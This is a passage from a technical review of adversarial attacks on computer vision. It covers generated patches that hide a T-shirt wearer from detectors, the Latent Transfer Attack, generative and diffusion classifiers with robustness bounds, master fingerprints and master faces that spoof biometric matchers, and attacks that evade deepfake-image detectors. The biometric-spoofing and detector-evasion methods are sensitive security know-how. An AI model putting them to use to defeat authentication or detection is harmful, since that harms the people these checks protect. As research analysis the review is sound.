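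For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed the patch made for YOLOv4-tiny on a T-shirt, at 30 by 40 centimetres. The wearer stood about two metres from a camera beside someone in an ordinary shirt, and both moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the wearer 24% of the time in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% outdoors. In another outdoor test, detection rose from 50.5% when the wearer faced the camera to 82.4% when they turned.

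This was a white-box test at close range. It also didn't include a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering part of the body. Even the plain grey square lowered YOLOv4-tiny's precision to 64.7% in the digital tests.

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) independently tested the approach on YOLOv3 in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*. They found that a pre-trained GAN produced realistic patches that performed about as well as conventional ones. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model instead and reported more natural patches, with attack performance they called "acceptable".

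### The Latent Transfer Attack

GANs limit which adversarial images an attacker can find. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists three drawbacks of an earlier attack that searches StyleGAN2's latent space in under 20,000 queries: the latent code has few dimensions, inverting an image introduces errors, and a GAN trained on faces can't be used for other kinds of images.

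The VAE inside Stable Diffusion reduces all three problems. It handles pictures of any kind, has its own encoder, and represents a 256 × 256 image with 4,096 numbers, compared with 120 for the BigGAN that Hu and colleagues used. In March 2026, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, used it to attack ImageNet classifiers. Their method, LTA, encodes a photograph x, then changes the code z to minimise

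−E[loss(f(t(decoder(z))), y)] + λ · mean over pixel values of max(|decoder(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

Here f is the surrogate classifier, y is the correct label and t is a random resizing and cropping. Averaging over t is the EOT method from the attacks on Defense-GAN. The second part penalises changes beyond the budget ε. The attack uses ε = 16/255 and λ = 10, and takes 150 steps, averaging over four transformations at each. Every ten steps, it slightly blurs the change to the code, which improves image quality but weakens the attack.

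The table compares LTA with four of the seven other attacks it was tested against, all using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA and BFA attack a network's internal features, GI-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The first two columns show average success against four other convolutional networks and four vision transformers. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures how close an image is to the original, in decibels, and a 6 dB drop means the typical pixel error has doubled. "Passed as original" is the share of images that viewers took for unmodified photographs.

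| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Through DiffPure | PSNR | Passed as original | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 63.9% | 22.3 dB | 19.0% | 38.1 |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 21.9% | 26.9 dB | 11.5% | 22.7 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 26.9% | 26.9 dB | not tested | 2.2 |
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 25.9 dB | 19.2% | 0.5 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 35.5% | 23.3 dB | 57.0% | 68.4 |

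Shaar and colleagues' headline result is an average success rate of 89.9% for LTA, against 83.4% for P2FA, which they call the best rival. Those averages include ResNet-50 itself, where both methods score 100%. On the eight unseen networks, LTA averages 88.7%, BFA 82.2% and P2FA 81.3%. LTA's lead over P2FA comes entirely from the transformers, since P2FA beats it on every unseen convolutional network.

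The researchers attribute LTA's success to the decoder, which turns changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture. Measurements confirm that LTA's perturbations are concentrated in low frequencies, which are gradual variations across the image rather than fine texture. This could explain LTA's result against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image before cleaning it. The noise destroys fine patterns but is more likely to leave broad ones intact.

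### How much comes from larger changes?

LTA enforces its budget of 16/255 only through a penalty, so the attack can exceed it. If no pixel value changed by more than 16/255, every image would have a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB. LTA averages 22.26 dB, so many of its images must exceed the budget. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its average success rate rises to 98.4%, but its PSNR falls to 18.75 dB.

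The penalty has so little effect because it is small compared with what the attacker gains by fooling the surrogate. If every pixel value changed by 32/255, twice the budget, the penalty would be 10 × 16/255, or about 0.63. Lowering the surrogate's probability for the correct label from 10% to 1% improves the attacker's objective by 2.3. Shaar and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this. Removing the penalty changed average success only from 89.9% to 90.3%, and success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the budget varied from 4/255 to 32/255. These results more likely mean that the stated budget barely restricts the attack than that smaller budgets give comparable transfer, as Shaar and colleagues conclude.

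The VAE itself causes some of the loss in quality. Encoding and decoding a photograph without changing the code gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, which accounts for about two fifths of the squared error at 22.26 dB. The size of the change doesn't fully explain how many classifiers the images fool, since DiffAttack's images have a similar PSNR but fool far fewer.

People noticed the changes easily. Eight viewers judged 50 clean photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks. They took 91.5% of the clean photographs for originals but only 19.0% of the LTA images, which is no better than the result for GI-FGSM, an attack that adds ordinary pixel noise. The study is small, as Shaar and colleagues say, but a gap of more than 70 points between clean and LTA images is unlikely to be due to chance.

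### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In their survey, Guo and colleagues assess attacks by success, transferability and imperceptibility, and note that stronger perturbations usually succeed more often but are easier to see. A higher success rate is therefore weak evidence of a better attack unless the images are equally close to the originals. The simplest check on LTA would be to clip each finished image to within 16/255 of the original and test it again. Shaar and colleagues avoided clipping during the search because re-encoding a clipped image would disturb the latent code, but a finished image doesn't need to be re-encoded.

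Their ablation, which switches parts of the method on and off, suggests that a strict limit could remove the lead. None of its eight optimised variants averages above 23.1 dB. The variant that reaches 23.1 dB leaves out EOT and succeeds 81.9% of the time, a lower rate than P2FA and BFA achieve with much smaller changes.

The competing attacks should also be tested with the same random transformations and a similar amount of computation. LTA computes 600 classifier gradients per image, and its success rate falls from 89.9% to 81.9% without EOT. The comparison also omits OPS, which had an 88.9% success rate through DiffPure in the February 2026 transferability benchmark, with the same surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The test images and settings may differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but OPS is the obvious attack to add.

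A pixel limit makes less sense for attacks meant to change an image's content. *IDATA* (2026), which describes a newer diffusion-based attack, argues that such limits prevent attackers from using changes in meaning. Song and colleagues' experiment offers the alternative of matching the attacks' success rates and then measuring how often people spot the altered images. They also had people label each image, whereas LTA's viewers judged only whether an image was modified.

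## Generative classifiers and the theory of unavoidable adversarial examples, from 2018

Defense-GAN and the autoencoder filters passed a cleaned image to an ordinary classifier, which was still as easy to fool as before. A generative classifier does without that second network. It models what the images of each class look like, then picks the class under which the input is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

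p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

where p(x|y) is the probability of image x under the model of class y, and p(y) is how common that class is. Random noise should be improbable under every class, so the model can recognise that it fits none of them. An ordinary classifier often gives noise a confident label.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. An attacker can fool an encoder, so they used the encoders only in training. To classify an image, their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), searches the latent space of each VAE. It tries 8,000 random codes, takes the best one and improves it with 50 gradient steps. The score for class y is

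max over z: log p(x|z) − KL(N(z, σ) ‖ N(0, 1))

which is the evidence lower bound with one best code in place of an average over codes. The class with the highest score wins. A small constant added to every class's exponentiated score makes the output nearly uniform when no VAE can reproduce the image.

The decoder's distribution is Gaussian, so log p(x|z) depends on the squared distance between x and the decoded image, which makes it possible to guarantee that small enough changes to x won't change the label. For example, ignoring the KL term, suppose the nearest image the "7" VAE can produce is 3 away from the input, and the nearest from any other VAE is 5 away. A change of size ε can raise the first distance to at most 3 + ε and lower the second to no less than 5 − ε, so the label can't change while ε is below 1. With the full formula, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.69 in the L2 norm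 over the MNIST test set, assuming the search finds the best latent code.

Schott and colleagues then ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. One attack, designed for ABS, moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. The table gives accuracy on MNIST. The L0 norm counts the pixels that an attacker changes.

| Classifier | No attack | L2, budget 1.5 | L-infinity, budget 0.3 | L0, budget 12 |
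|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Mądry and colleagues' network resists only attacks under L-infinity, the norm it was trained on. ABS does much better under the other two norms but has almost no resistance under L-infinity. Rounding every pixel to black or white raises its L-infinity accuracy to 77% but halves its accuracy under L2. The 77% can't all be due to the generative model, because rounding suits MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white already, and raises even the ordinary network's L-infinity accuracy from 0% to 64%.

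The images that fooled ABS often looked like something between two digits and might also make a person hesitate. But ABS's search keeps attackers from computing exact gradients, as Defense-GAN's did, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. Their attacks needed an L2 change of 2.3 to fool ABS on half the images, more than three times the change it is guaranteed to withstand on average. A better attack could succeed with a change anywhere between those two sizes.

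### From digits to photographs

On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, a preliminary version of ABS was only 54% accurate. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) investigated why, using flow models, which are invertible networks that compute p(x|y) exactly. A flow model trained only to assign the images high probability reached 56.8% accuracy. The model needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 10,800 bits in total. Knowing which of the ten classes the image belongs to saves at most 3.3 of those bits, so getting the class right barely improves the training objective. Adding classification terms to the objective raised accuracy to 84.0%.

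Fetaya and colleagues also let the classifier reject images with low likelihood, and adapted their attacks to avoid rejection. The boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's decisions, starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the image under attack while keeping the wrong label. It succeeded without being rejected on every CIFAR-10 image within an L2 distance of 33/255 (0.13), and on no MNIST image within 1.5.

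The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models differ in how they score blends of two images. Nearly every path from one MNIST digit to another passed through blends that the model rejected. On CIFAR-10, the model rated blends as slightly more probable on average than real photographs, and the rejection threshold excluded 21% of real test photographs but no blends. When the researchers pasted CIFAR-10 backgrounds behind MNIST digits, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly but again accepted blends. So the failure comes from the large amount of detail unrelated to the class, even when the classes are easy to distinguish.

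A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily help, as Fetaya and colleagues proved with an artificial example. Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell around a ball, with, say, 0.1% inside the ball. Class 1 lies far away, except for 0.0001% inside the ball. A point in the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. In 3,072 dimensions, with a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball takes up about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the combined volume. The model therefore gives class 0 almost no probability in the ball and classifies points there as class 1.

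An attacker can move nearly any class 0 image into the ball with a change of about 1% of the radius. The model then misclassifies the image with confidence and assigns it a higher likelihood than before, so no likelihood threshold can detect the attack. The model is still very close to the true distribution in KL divergence, because it misplaces only 0.1% of one class.

Hybrids of classifiers and generative models did no better on photographs. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) tested JEM, a hybrid reputed to be about as robust as adversarially trained classifiers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.11% under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

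### A limit for every classifier

These failures could be the fault of the models, or the task itself could be impossible. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit that applies to all classifiers, generative or not. They assume that

- every image is g(z), where g is a generator and z is a code with d coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian;
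- the generator is smooth, so that moving the code by t changes the image by at most L · t (the full theorem allows other functions of t);
- no class contains more than half of the images.

Then the share of images whose label some change of size η or less will alter is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%, and at η = 3L it is 98.6%. If the images are scaled so that their typical norm matches that of the codes, about √d, and L is then 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. Every classifier is therefore vulnerable to small changes when the generator is smooth and its latent space is high-dimensional.

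The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Any classifier with two equally common labels, A and B, divides the latent space into two sets of codes, each with probability one half. Set A can be enlarged by adding every code within a distance t of it. By the inequality, a set with a flat boundary grows least, from one half to Φ(t), the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations. For t = 2 that is 97.7%, so at most 2.3% of all codes are further than 2 from A, and at most 2.3% are further than 2 from B. At least 95.4% of codes therefore have a code with the other label within a distance of 2, and the generator turns that step into an image change of at most 2L. The 83% above is lower because it comes from a simplified formula that also covers more than two classes.

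The same argument also applies to adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of generated images, then at least 73% of images have a single change of size 2L or less that alters both classifiers' labels.

To compare the limit with real classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues trained GANs with 100-number codes on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table shows the change needed to fool the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a percentage of the typical image norm. "In range" means that the altered image also had to be one the generator could produce.

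| Classifier | Code: limit | Code: measured | Image: limit | Image: measured, in range | Image: measured, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 1.6% | 0.66% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.6% | 0.30% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 1.6% | 0.36% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For changes to the latent code, the classifiers' robustness is within a factor of two to five of the theorem's limit. For changes to the image, the limit is 50 times the size of the perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained network and 500 times the size of those that fooled the ordinary one. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of the tiny perturbations that attackers use. Some of the gap comes from cautious estimates of the generator's smoothness.

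Under the theorem, a classifier also counts as fooled whenever its label changes, even if the new label is correct. If a small change really turns a 3 into an 8, a perfect classifier that changes its answer counts as fooled. Fawzi and colleagues accept that the limit therefore applies to human vision too. If people resist small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space.

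### Counting only mistakes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, counted only wrong answers and gave each class its own generator. If a classifier gets a share α of a class wrong, then the share of that class within ε of a mistake is at least about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

With α = 1%, this is 9% for ε = L and 37% for ε = 2L, so a few mistakes put many images at risk. The bound's practical value depends on the size of L. Zhang and colleagues estimated L at 27 for an ordinary GAN trained on MNIST, which makes the Fawzi bound uninformative for any L2 budget below 3.0, already a large change to a digit. Separate generators for each digit are smoother, with L around 8 to 10 for the first five digits.

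They trained classifiers on images from these conditional GANs and compared their robust accuracy with the new limit. On generated digits with an L2 budget of 3, the limit was 97.2%, and the best classifier reached 58.9%. On small generated photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a budget of 2, the figures were 81.8% and 49.1%. They estimated L from samples, which tends to give too low a value, but a higher L would raise the limits further. So at these budgets, the known theorems don't make adversarial examples inevitable.

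### On and off the manifold

When Zhang and colleagues restricted the attacker to images the generator could produce, the classifiers were far more robust, often close to the limit. Most of the vulnerability came from images outside the generator's range. Stutz, Hein and Schiele had directly studied this distinction between images on and off the manifold in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They built the FONTS dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated, so they knew the manifold of possible images exactly. For EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, they approximated the manifold with a separate VAE-GAN for each class.

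Ordinary PGD moved images off the manifold at almost a right angle. On FONTS, the point on the manifold nearest to the perturbed image was nearly always the original image. To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues encoded an image, changed each coordinate of the code by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result with the correct class's decoder. Using that decoder should preserve the true label. These attacks removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, and such examples were much harder to find than ordinary PGD ones.

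As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed without adversarial training. On-manifold examples thus behave like ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for. This fits the formula above, in which fewer mistakes leave fewer codes close to a mistake. Training on these examples improved accuracy considerably on FONTS and EMNIST, but hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs matched the data less well. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold images weren't realistic, so the evidence for photographs of faces is weak.

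### From a learned generator to real images

Results measured on a GAN's output may not hold for real images. Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for real images, in which the upper bound on the average distance to a label change grows by δ, the earth-mover distance between generated and real images. This bound is useful only if δ is smaller than the perturbations being studied. GANs of the period probably fell far short of that on CIFAR-10, where Defense-GAN's projection alone had more than halved accuracy on clean images.

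In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure the classifier's own class regions without using a generator. They start from random noise, change it until the network is 90% confident in a chosen class, repeat this many times, and estimate how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for the real photographs in a class. They argue that adversarial examples exist because each class region fills nearly all of image space, so every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

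The correlation is suggestive, but the method may produce part of it. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples keep almost all the variety of the noise they started from, so a high dimension is partly another measure of how easily the network is fooled. The toy model, which treats each region as an ellipsoid, also has a limitation. It puts a random point at an L2 distance of about 7 (a squared distance of about 50) from a full-dimensional region, but a budget of 8/255 per value allows a distance of at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

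### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models revived generative classifiers by modelling photographs far better. A class-conditional diffusion model receives an image x_t with noise ε added at level t, together with a class y, and predicts the noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use the prediction error to approximate the likelihood:

log p(x|y) ≈ −E[w_t · ‖predicted noise − ε‖²]

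where w_t is a weight for each noise level. The classifier adds noise at many levels and picks the class with the smallest average error. The right-hand side is again an evidence lower bound, up to a constant, so the principle is that of ABS without the search for a code.

They found that an optimal diffusion model would, in theory, have 100% robust accuracy. But their optimal model has minimal error on the test images as well as the training images, so it can in effect match each attacked image to its own original. Their trained model did much worse, so they added a step before classification that changes the input by up to 8/255 per value to make it more probable under the model, whatever its class. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, mostly under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks.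 The last column gives accuracy under an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training (L-infinity) | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

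Two other generative classifiers in the comparison scored 0% under all three attacks. RDC's advantage is greatest against attacks that adversarial training didn't cover. But the shifted-pixel attack didn't lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, which can also happen when an attack isn't working properly.

Under L-infinity, the extra step accounts for more than half of RDC's accuracy, so the result depends on how well the attacks handled that step. The main attack used BPDA and treated the step as the identity function. Another attack used exact gradients, but memory allowed only one round of the step instead of the usual five. With one round, accuracy was 69.5% under exact gradients and 69.9% under BPDA, and Chen and colleagues concluded that BPDA is strong enough. A third attack, which also searched for images with high probability under the diffusion model, left accuracy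 at 77.5%. Agreement at one round doesn't show that the two methods would agree at five, and BPDA had badly overestimated the robustness of Defense-GAN, which also runs an optimisation loop. The 75.7% is therefore best read as an upper limit. The one-round figure from exact gradients is about level with adversarial training.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports a similar result. A classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2.0 without further training had 79.5% accuracy under L-infinity AutoAttack, while ordinary networks scored 0.5% or less.

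A certificate avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that a diffusion classifier's output can change only gradually with its input. For the plain version, this guarantees an average L2 distance of just 0.156 and can never guarantee more than 0.39. They got further with randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise of size σ and takes a vote. If the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and no other gets more than p_B, the label is safe within

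R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Because the classifier receives noisy inputs, they derived a likelihood bound for noisy images. On CIFAR-10 they certified 82.2% of images at an L2 distance of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, with 91.2% accuracy on clean images. These guarantees don't confirm RDC's L-infinity result, because the L-infinity budget allows L2 changes of up to 1.7.

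Computation is the other obstacle. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a diffusion-based purifier, estimates that RDC takes several hundred times as much computation to run as that purifier. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation for their certified classifiers by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, partly by ruling out unlikely classes early. Even so, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.

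## Generated faces and fingerprints against recognition systems and detectors, from 2018

A biometric check decides whether two images come from the same person, unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which pick a label from a fixed list. It converts each image into a list of numbers called a template, compares the new template with the one stored at enrolment, and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. The operator sets the similarity threshold by choosing a false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 0.1%, a stranger should get through about once in a thousand comparisons.

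That rate is an average over ordinary faces or fingers. An attacker can use a GAN to search for an image that matches far more people than average, without knowing anything about the person they want to impersonate.

### One fingerprint for many people

Fingerprint sensors on phones are small and capture only part of a finger, so phones store several partial prints of each enrolled finger. A new print needs to match only one of them. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues exploited this weakness in *DeepMasterPrints* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018). They trained a Wasserstein GAN on fingerprint images, then searched its latent space for a single print that matched as many people as possible.

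A commercial fingerprint matcher gives no gradients, so the search used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of random codes, generates a print from each and counts the people each print matches. It then draws the next batch from a distribution centred nearer the best codes, and learns which coordinates work well together. Each search ran for three days.

The dataset had 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, half of whom were used for the search and half for testing. The table shows the share of people in the test half that a single generated print matched. The GAN was trained on scans from a phone-type sensor. The search used the VeriFinger matcher and had no access to the other two matchers. The second column gives an upper limit on the share that an ordinary print would match, given that it is compared with 12 partial prints per person.

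| False match rate | Ordinary print, at most | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 12% | 76.7% | 31.4% | 25.3% |

At 0.1%, which Bontrager and colleagues consider a realistic setting, the print matched about 19 times as many people as the maximum for an ordinary print. An earlier method that produced templates instead of images had matched 6.6% with a single attempt. At the strictest setting, the attack hardly worked, matching only four of the 360 people (1.1%).

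The evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks. Bontrager and colleagues describe their prints as roughly 10 times more effective than a random image on Innovatrics, but that comparison seems to ignore the 12 chances each print has to match a person. Compared with the ceiling for an ordinary print given 12 chances, the gain at the two looser settings is only two to three times. A second print, from a GAN trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.1% of people on Bozorth3 at the 0.1% setting but only 0.8% on Innovatrics, a rate that an ordinary print might reach.

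Even without a search, the GAN's random outputs had twice the false match rate of real prints, probably because the generator produces common features more often than they occur in real fingers.

### Master faces

In *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues used StyleGAN to apply the same idea to whole faces. They scored each face by its average similarity to everyone in a database, because counting matches would have given the search no guidance until it found its first match. A search took less than a day on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. On the recognition system used in the search, the best face matched about 35% of the people in one database. But the attack beat the normal false match rate in only four of 16 combinations of master face, recognition system and database.

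In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggest that one face can match many people because recognition systems spread faces unevenly across template space. A face in a crowded region falls within matching distance of many others. Their searches for such faces often ended at children or old men, groups that were rare in the training data and whose members the systems probably distinguish poorly.

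They also printed two master faces, displayed them on a laptop and photographed them with a phone and a camera. They reported success in 19 of 24 tests, but a test only had to exceed the normal false match rate to count as a success. The normal rate was already 10% to 11% in these tests, and one success was a rate of 13.4% against a normal 10.8%. None of the systems checked whether a live person was present.

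Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, used stricter settings, with a false match rate of about 0.1% for two of their three systems. They added a small network that predicted which codes were promising, so that the search evaluated only those. A single face matched between 16.6% and 21.6% of 1,711 people who were not used in the search. Nine faces, each aimed at people the earlier ones had missed, covered 44% to 64% of a database of 5,749 people, but this result is less impressive because the search had used the same people. They later extended the method to 3D face recognition in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), and reported coverage of 40% to 50% on two systems.

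In one failed experiment, they found nine points in one system's template space that together lay within matching distance of about 92% of the people. They then trained a network to turn those points into pictures, but the best picture matched only about 2%. The template space evidently had room for much better master faces than the GAN search had found, if someone could produce the images.

### Do master faces work on other systems?

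Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the master faces published by both groups on six newer recognition systems. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched an average of 0.01% to 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary stranger's photograph would. They did no better on the database used to create them, so they appear to have failed because the recognition systems were different, not because the people were.

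This result is strong evidence that reusing a master face on an unknown system doesn't work. It doesn't show that the newer systems have no master faces, because Terhörst and colleagues didn't search for new ones. They also argued from geometry that a master face could cover only a negligible share of people in a system that separates everyone perfectly. But assuming perfect separation rules out the crowded regions the attack depends on, and the argument extrapolates from at most 10 dimensions to the 128 or 512 that real systems use.

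Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, observed that many applications rely on a commercial face comparison service and disclose which one, so an attacker can buy access to the same service. Its similarity scores reveal how templates are arranged relative to one another. Buying these scores from Amazon's service cost about $100. Like Shmelkin and colleagues in their failed experiment, Paik and Hwang chose points in template space that cover many people, but they used a better method to reconstruct faces from those points.

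The table shows the share of people in a standard photo dataset whom the attacker could impersonate on Amazon's service within a fixed number of attempts.

| False match rate | 5 ordinary faces | 5 master faces | 30 ordinary faces | 30 master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.49% | 1.37% | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.29% | 0.82% |
| 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.046% | 0.041% | 0.114% |

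The master faces beat ordinary ones in every row, but most attempts to impersonate a particular person would still fail. The danger is greater when a system accepts anyone on a list. If each of N people has an independent chance ρ of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ. At a false match rate of 0.01%, a set of five ordinary faces would open a door shared by 1,000 employees 39% of the time, and a set of five master faces would open it 76% of the time. Such a door needs a much stricter threshold even without master faces.

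Paik and Hwang tested digital images and did not attack any system in use. As a countermeasure, they suggest adding noise to the scores the service returns, since small errors in the scores already seemed to weaken the attack on Amazon.

### Glasses and make-up

*Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that a person can wear, whereas a master face has to replace the attacker's own face in front of the camera. Sharif and colleagues trained a generator to design patterns for eyeglass frames. A discriminator that had seen real frames kept the designs plausible, while a second loss rewarded the generator when the recognition system misidentified the wearer. AdvGAN later combined the same two goals. The glasses could hide the wearer's identity or make the system mistake the wearer for a chosen person, and some designs worked for several wearers.

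*Adv-Makeup* (2021) moved the pattern to the skin around the eyes, where a generator blends it in as eye shadow. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022) uses the same technique to protect people. A GAN adds make-up to a photograph before its owner posts it, so that recognition systems link it to the wrong identity. The protection depends on transfer, because the owner doesn't know which system will process the picture. Whoever runs that system can also switch to a newer one after others have saved copies of the picture, which the owner can't update.

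### Fooling detectors of generated images

Platforms can also try to detect generated faces. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, tested a leading detector that had an AUC of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the time it rated a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one.

| Attack | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
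| Changing the lowest bit of pixel values | 0.0005 |
| Altering 1% of the image area | 0.08 |
| Adding one fixed pattern in the generator's latent space | 0.17 |
| Transfer attack, without access to the detector | 0.22 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so after each attack the detector usually rated the generated images as more likely to be real than the real ones. The latent-space attack shifts StyleGAN's input by the same amount each time, rather than editing the finished image, and StyleGAN then produces faces that the detector tends to classify as real.

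Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained a network to do the editing. Their network, Tricker, is an autoencoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. Like the attack networks that followed AdvGAN, it needs the detector's gradients only in training. For a generated image x and an output x̃, it minimises

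−α · log p(real | x̃) + β · RMSE(x, x̃)

where p is the detector's probability and RMSE is the root mean square difference between the images. The first term rewards fooling the detector, and the second keeps the picture close to the original.

The tests covered four detectors. GramNet examines texture, SPAI examines the image's frequencies, and RINE and D³ use features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The images came from five generators, one of them a GAN. Before any attack, the detectors' recall, the share of generated images they caught, averaged 90.4%. When Tricker attacked the detector it had been trained against, recall fell to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for MIG, an iterative attack designed to transfer well to other models.

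Tricker transferred less well between detectors than between image generators. Detectors it had not trained against kept an average recall of 68.0%, compared with 45.8% for MIG. Training against RINE reduced GramNet's recall to 6.2%, but training against GramNet had no effect on RINE, which still had a recall of 96.4%. A Tricker trained on one generator's images usually still fooled the same detector on images from others, although D³ caught 42.6% of BigGAN images when the attack had trained on the other four generators.

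Tricker's main advantage is speed. It takes less than two and a half hours to train on average, then alters an image in 13 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 to 16 seconds for MIG. Including training time, Tricker is faster once the attacker has about 600 to 8,000 images to alter, depending on the detector.

Platforms usually compress and resize pictures posted online. The table shows average recall after such processing. "Same" means the detector used to build the attack, and "other" means the remaining three.

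| Processing | No attack | Tricker, same | Tricker, other | MIG, same | MIG, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0.7% | 68.0% | 1.6% | 45.8% |
| JPEG compression | 55.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% | 0.5% | 46.4% |
| Blurring | 86.1% | 59.2% | 81.0% | 25.4% | 77.8% |
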